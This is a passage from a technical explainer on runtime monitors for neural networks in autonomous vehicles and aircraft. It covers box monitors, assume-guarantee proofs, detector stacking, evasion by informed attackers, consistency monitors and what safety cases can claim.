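Box monitors also have a use that doesn't require wrong answers to look unusual. According to the 2023 tutorial, two groups arrived at box monitors independently at about the same time, and one of them, the group that studied the Audi network, needed the boxes for a proof. The method has three steps:

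1. Record a box B around the training data's activation vectors at a late layer.
2. Use a solver to prove that no vector h in B makes the later layers produce an output in a specified unsafe set.
3. Run a monitor that checks, for every new input, whether its activation vector lies in B.

This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof assumes that h lies in B and guarantees that the output is not in the unsafe set, and the monitor checks the assumption on each input. The solver examines only the layers after the monitored one, so it can ignore millions of pixels and most of the network.

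Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two neurons, and the output is a steering command:

y = 2h₁ − h₂

In training, h₁ ranged from 0 to 1 and h₂ from 0 to 0.5. Within these ranges, the largest possible output of y = 2h₁ − h₂ is 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, and the smallest is 2 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. If a command above 3 would make the vehicle skid, no accepted input can produce one. This holds for a normal image, an image taken with a dirty lens or an attack designed with full knowledge of the monitor. An image that gives h = (1.8, 0.2) would produce y = 3.4, but the monitor flags it because h₁ is above 1.

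The proof shows that the network's output stays within a permitted range, but not that the command suits the road. An attacker may be able to make the network output 2 where the right command is −0.5. Both values are in that range, so the guarantee would hold even if the vehicle left the road.

The monitor also has to enforce the same box the solver used. If engineers later widen the interval for h₁ to [0, 1.6] to reduce false alarms, an accepted input can produce y = 3.2 and the proof no longer applies. Monitors that tolerate a few values outside their intervals cause a bigger problem. If one of the two neurons may take any value, h₁ could be 5 and y could be 10. Rounding in the deployed network can also affect y, so the proof should include a margin for it.

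A simple box is often too loose for a useful proof. In the Audi study, Cheng and colleagues sometimes also had to record the smallest and largest differences between neighboring neurons. In the steering example, suppose h₁ never exceeded h₂ by more than 0.7 in training. If the monitor checks this too, h₁ can reach 1 only when h₂ is at least 0.3, and the largest possible output falls from 2 to 1.7.

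For a fixed limit such as 3, however, a much simpler check that rejects any command above 3 gives the same protection without a solver or a record of activations. The proof guarantees in advance that this check will never have to reject a command produced from an accepted input, which is useful when a rejected command is itself a problem. But the proof adds no protection against attackers beyond what the check provides.

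### Conditions that an attacker can change

Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove more ambitious properties of the Audi network, which depended on what was in the image. One was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. No list of constraints on pixels can define "the road bends to the right", so they trained a second small network, which they call an input property characterizer, to recognize right-hand bends from the activations in a late layer. The solver then looked for a vector in the recorded region for which the characterizer detects a right-hand bend and the main network suggests steering far to the left.

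It found none, so the property holds for accepted inputs, provided the characterizer is right. The training data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, with variations in weather and lane. The researchers couldn't prove a stricter property, that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right. They suspect a limitation of the network caused this, in which case the property may be false.

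The researchers also considered a characterizer that makes mistakes. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend but the characterizer doesn't report it. The proof doesn't cover these images, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network also behaves safely on all the images used to train the characterizer.

That probability describes images that arrive by chance. An attacker can look for an image of a right-hand bend that the characterizer fails to recognize. If the image's activations stay in the recorded region, the conditional proof places no limit on how far left the car steers. Nobody appears to have tried this on the Audi network, but the conditional proof takes account of the road only through the characterizer, which an attacker may be able to fool. The unconditional proof holds against every attacker, but it simply limits the output,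 whatever the road looks like.

Classifiers benefit less from this approach because few classes are unsafe to report in every situation. For example, "speed limit 60" is dangerous to report at a stop sign but correct at a 60 sign. Proofs that every input with a certain pattern gets a certain answer have the same limit, since an altered image of a 7 can produce the pattern for a 1.

### When the monitor and the network fail together

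Safety engineers combine barriers because independent barriers rarely fail at the same time. If a network is wrong on 1 input in 100 and an independent monitor misses 1 error in 10, a wrong answer gets through on 1 input in 1,000. Real components share some weaknesses, so the true rate may be higher.

An activation monitor is far from independent of its network because it reads values that the network has computed. If the early layers turn a stop sign into the features of a speed limit sign, the monitor receives those features too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor is valid only if the representations it reads are correct. Hodge and colleagues likewise note that when a detector uses the network's own features, its performance is closely tied to the network's.

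An attacker makes this worse by searching for an input on which both components fail, so multiplying their average failure rates does not estimate the chance that both fail under attack.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more selective check of internal values. The method first identifies the features that the final part of the network uses to compute its answer. At runtime, the system discards the answer when those features are missing, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. This could catch a confident answer with no support in the image. But an attack could pass the check by producing those features from an image that should not produce them, because the check also depends on what the early layers have computed.

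More independent evidence has to come from outside the layer. The 2023 tutorial lists three sources: other sensors, knowledge about the world such as the laws of motion, and consistency over time. Radar can detect an obstacle without using the camera network's features. An object that vanishes for one image and then returns has probably been there all along. An attacker can try to fool these checks too, but changing a camera image has no effect on radar, and a check over time forces the attacker to keep up the deception.

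### Stacking detectors

Combining several weak detectors may make a stronger one, and this helped somewhat with ordinary errors in the runway experiment. The position check, the image statistics and the box monitor each caught between 20% and 23% of the network's errors when used alone. Together they caught 48%, so they mostly caught different errors.

Combining three detectors added little protection against an attacker who knew about them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested the combination on CIFAR-10. One detector was trained on images, and the other two, Metzen and colleagues' detector and kernel density estimation, read hidden activations. The combined system flagged an image if any of the three did. Without detectors, an attacker had to change an image by an average of 0.11 (L2 norm) to get a wrong answer. The combined system raised that average to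 0.18, which was still imperceptible.

The detectors shared weaknesses. Of the adversarial inputs designed to evade the image-based detector, 96% also evaded kernel density estimation, although the two use very different data. Only about 20% of the inputs designed to evade kernel density estimation also evaded the others. A stack of detectors can therefore be harder to evade than its weakest member without being much harder to evade than its strongest.

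The result concerns only three detectors, and a better combination may exist, but it shows that engineers can't estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the detectors' individual miss rates. Kaya and colleagues' attack on all layers suggests the same is true of monitors at several layers, because the attacker can add each one to the objective. Each additional detector also brings its own false alarms, and an attacker who wants to force a false alarm has to trigger only one detector.

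### Comparing the answers to similar inputs

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of monitor, which compares a network's answers rather than examining its activations. The monitor keeps a history of the network's past inputs and answers. When a new input arrives, the monitor searches the history for inputs within a distance ε. If any of them got a clearly different answer, it raises an alarm and lists those inputs.

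This avoids the problem of identical activation vectors because the monitor doesn't use the layer's activations. In the two-input network, (0.25, 0.05) passes the box monitor because it produces the same activations as an ordinary input of class B. But it lies 0.05 from (0.2, 0), which the network classifies as A. If (0.2, 0) is in the history and ε is at least 0.05, this monitor raises an alarm.

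The monitor requires no information about the network's structure, so it works with networks that are far too large for a solver. Gupta and colleagues ran it on models with more than 350 million parameters and images with about 150,000 values. Each check took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, and the slower checks would finish too late for a car that processes ten images per second.

In the paper's tests, the monitor was run on image classifiers as they processed sequences that included deliberately altered images. It found conflicting answers even in classifiers trained to resist small changes. On CIFAR-10, the most robust classifier had about a fifth as many conflicts as the least robust one. The paper presents the monitor as an addition to robust training, not a replacement.

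The monitor has a serious gap as a safety barrier because it detects an adversarial input only if its history contains a close enough neighbor with a different answer. If an attacker submits only the altered image, the monitor has nothing to compare it with. Filling the history with training images would be of limited help, because two images of the same digit usually differ by far more than a typical perturbation budget. An alarm also doesn't identify which of the two answers is wrong. If the altered image arrives first, the monitor accepts it and raises the alarm when the unaltered one arrives.

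The absence of alarms is weak evidence too. Gupta and colleagues prove that a network with no conflicting answers anywhere will never trigger the monitor, but that a run without alarms doesn't establish that the network has no conflicting answers. The inputs that would have caused a conflict may not have appeared.

Engineers can produce similar inputs themselves instead of keeping a history. A defense called feature squeezing compares the network's answer on an image with its answers on simplified copies that have fewer colors or less detail. Warren He and colleagues evaded a version with two kinds of copies on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. The average change was 0.60, less than the 0.95 they had needed to evade color reduction alone. Such comparisons are therefore no more reliable than activation monitoring once the attacker includes them in the objective.

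### What safety assurance asks of a monitor

Before deploying a safety-critical system, developers usually write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This environment is called the operational design domain. For a car, it might include motorways in daylight and exclude snow. Hodge and colleagues review how detectors of unfamiliar inputs can support a safety case.

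The review recommends requirements that developers can measure. For example, a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate can be tested, but "a robust detector" is too vague. The review also warns that a good score does not prove safety, since a component that works 99% of the time may still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. Safety depends on how an error in the network affects the whole vehicle, and the review finds that most research examines only the network.

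A measurable requirement for detecting adversarial inputs also needs to specify the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. Without these, "detect 95% of adversarial inputs" has no clear meaning, because DLA and NIC met similar targets against fixed attacks but did much worse against attackers who knew about the detectors.

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the "situation representation", which is the network's internal picture of the scene. The study of the landing system describes this guidance and argues that the first two already have established monitoring methods, while the internal picture has lacked a monitor. Activation monitors are an obvious candidate, but these categories don't determine whether a monitor has to withstand an attack, so the safety case has to specify that.

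Older standards help only in part. The 2023 tutorial leaves hardware faults to ISO 26262, the established standard for electronic systems in cars, and concentrates on errors that occur when the hardware works as intended. It finds no rigorous method for designing, verifying and validating detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues cite a similar but broader judgment that current safety standards do not adequately address the specific problems of autonomous systems.

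### Claims a safety case could make

A threat model states what an attacker can change and what the attacker knows. The table compares two threat models, one where disturbances arise only by chance and one where an attacker knows the network and the monitor and can alter the input but can't tamper with the software.

| Claim | Chance disturbances | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags a stated share of errors | Supportable by tests on representative disturbances | Not supportable by tests on known attacks |
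| No accepted input produces an output in the unsafe set | Supportable by a proof over the whole box | Supportable by the same proof |
| The monitor flags every wrong answer within ε of certain listed images | Supportable by a solver | Supportable for those images and that ε |
| Every accepted answer is correct | Not supportable | Not supportable |
| False alarms stay below a stated rate | Supportable by tests | Not supportable by tests on ordinary inputs |
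| The system is safe even if the monitor flags everything | Supportable if the fallback is safe without the network | Supportable if the attacker can't also disable the fallback |

Tests on chance disturbances have to resemble the conditions in which the system will operate. Test results for fog don't establish how the monitor handles a scratched lens, and the runway detector's results varied widely between kinds of corruption. The claim also applies to only one network. Guérin and colleagues point out that networks differ in which inputs they get right, so the best monitor differs too. After retraining, engineers have to rebuild the record and repeat the tests and proofs.

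Some systems face an attacker between these two cases, one who can alter the input but has no access to the network. Attacks prepared on a different network succeed less often and are easier to detect, so a developer could report a detection rate for such attacks. That rate would apply only if the network stayed secret for as long as the system was in use. A network in a vehicle sold to the public is hard to keep secret, because anybody can buy the vehicle and examine its software.

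Publishing the network and the recorded box would not weaken the claim about unsafe outputs. But an attacker who can edit the stored intervals can make the monitor accept anything, so the intervals need protection against tampering. The safety case also needs another barrier for everything the proof doesn't cover, including a permitted steering command on the wrong road, and that barrier must get its evidence from somewhere other than the monitored layer.
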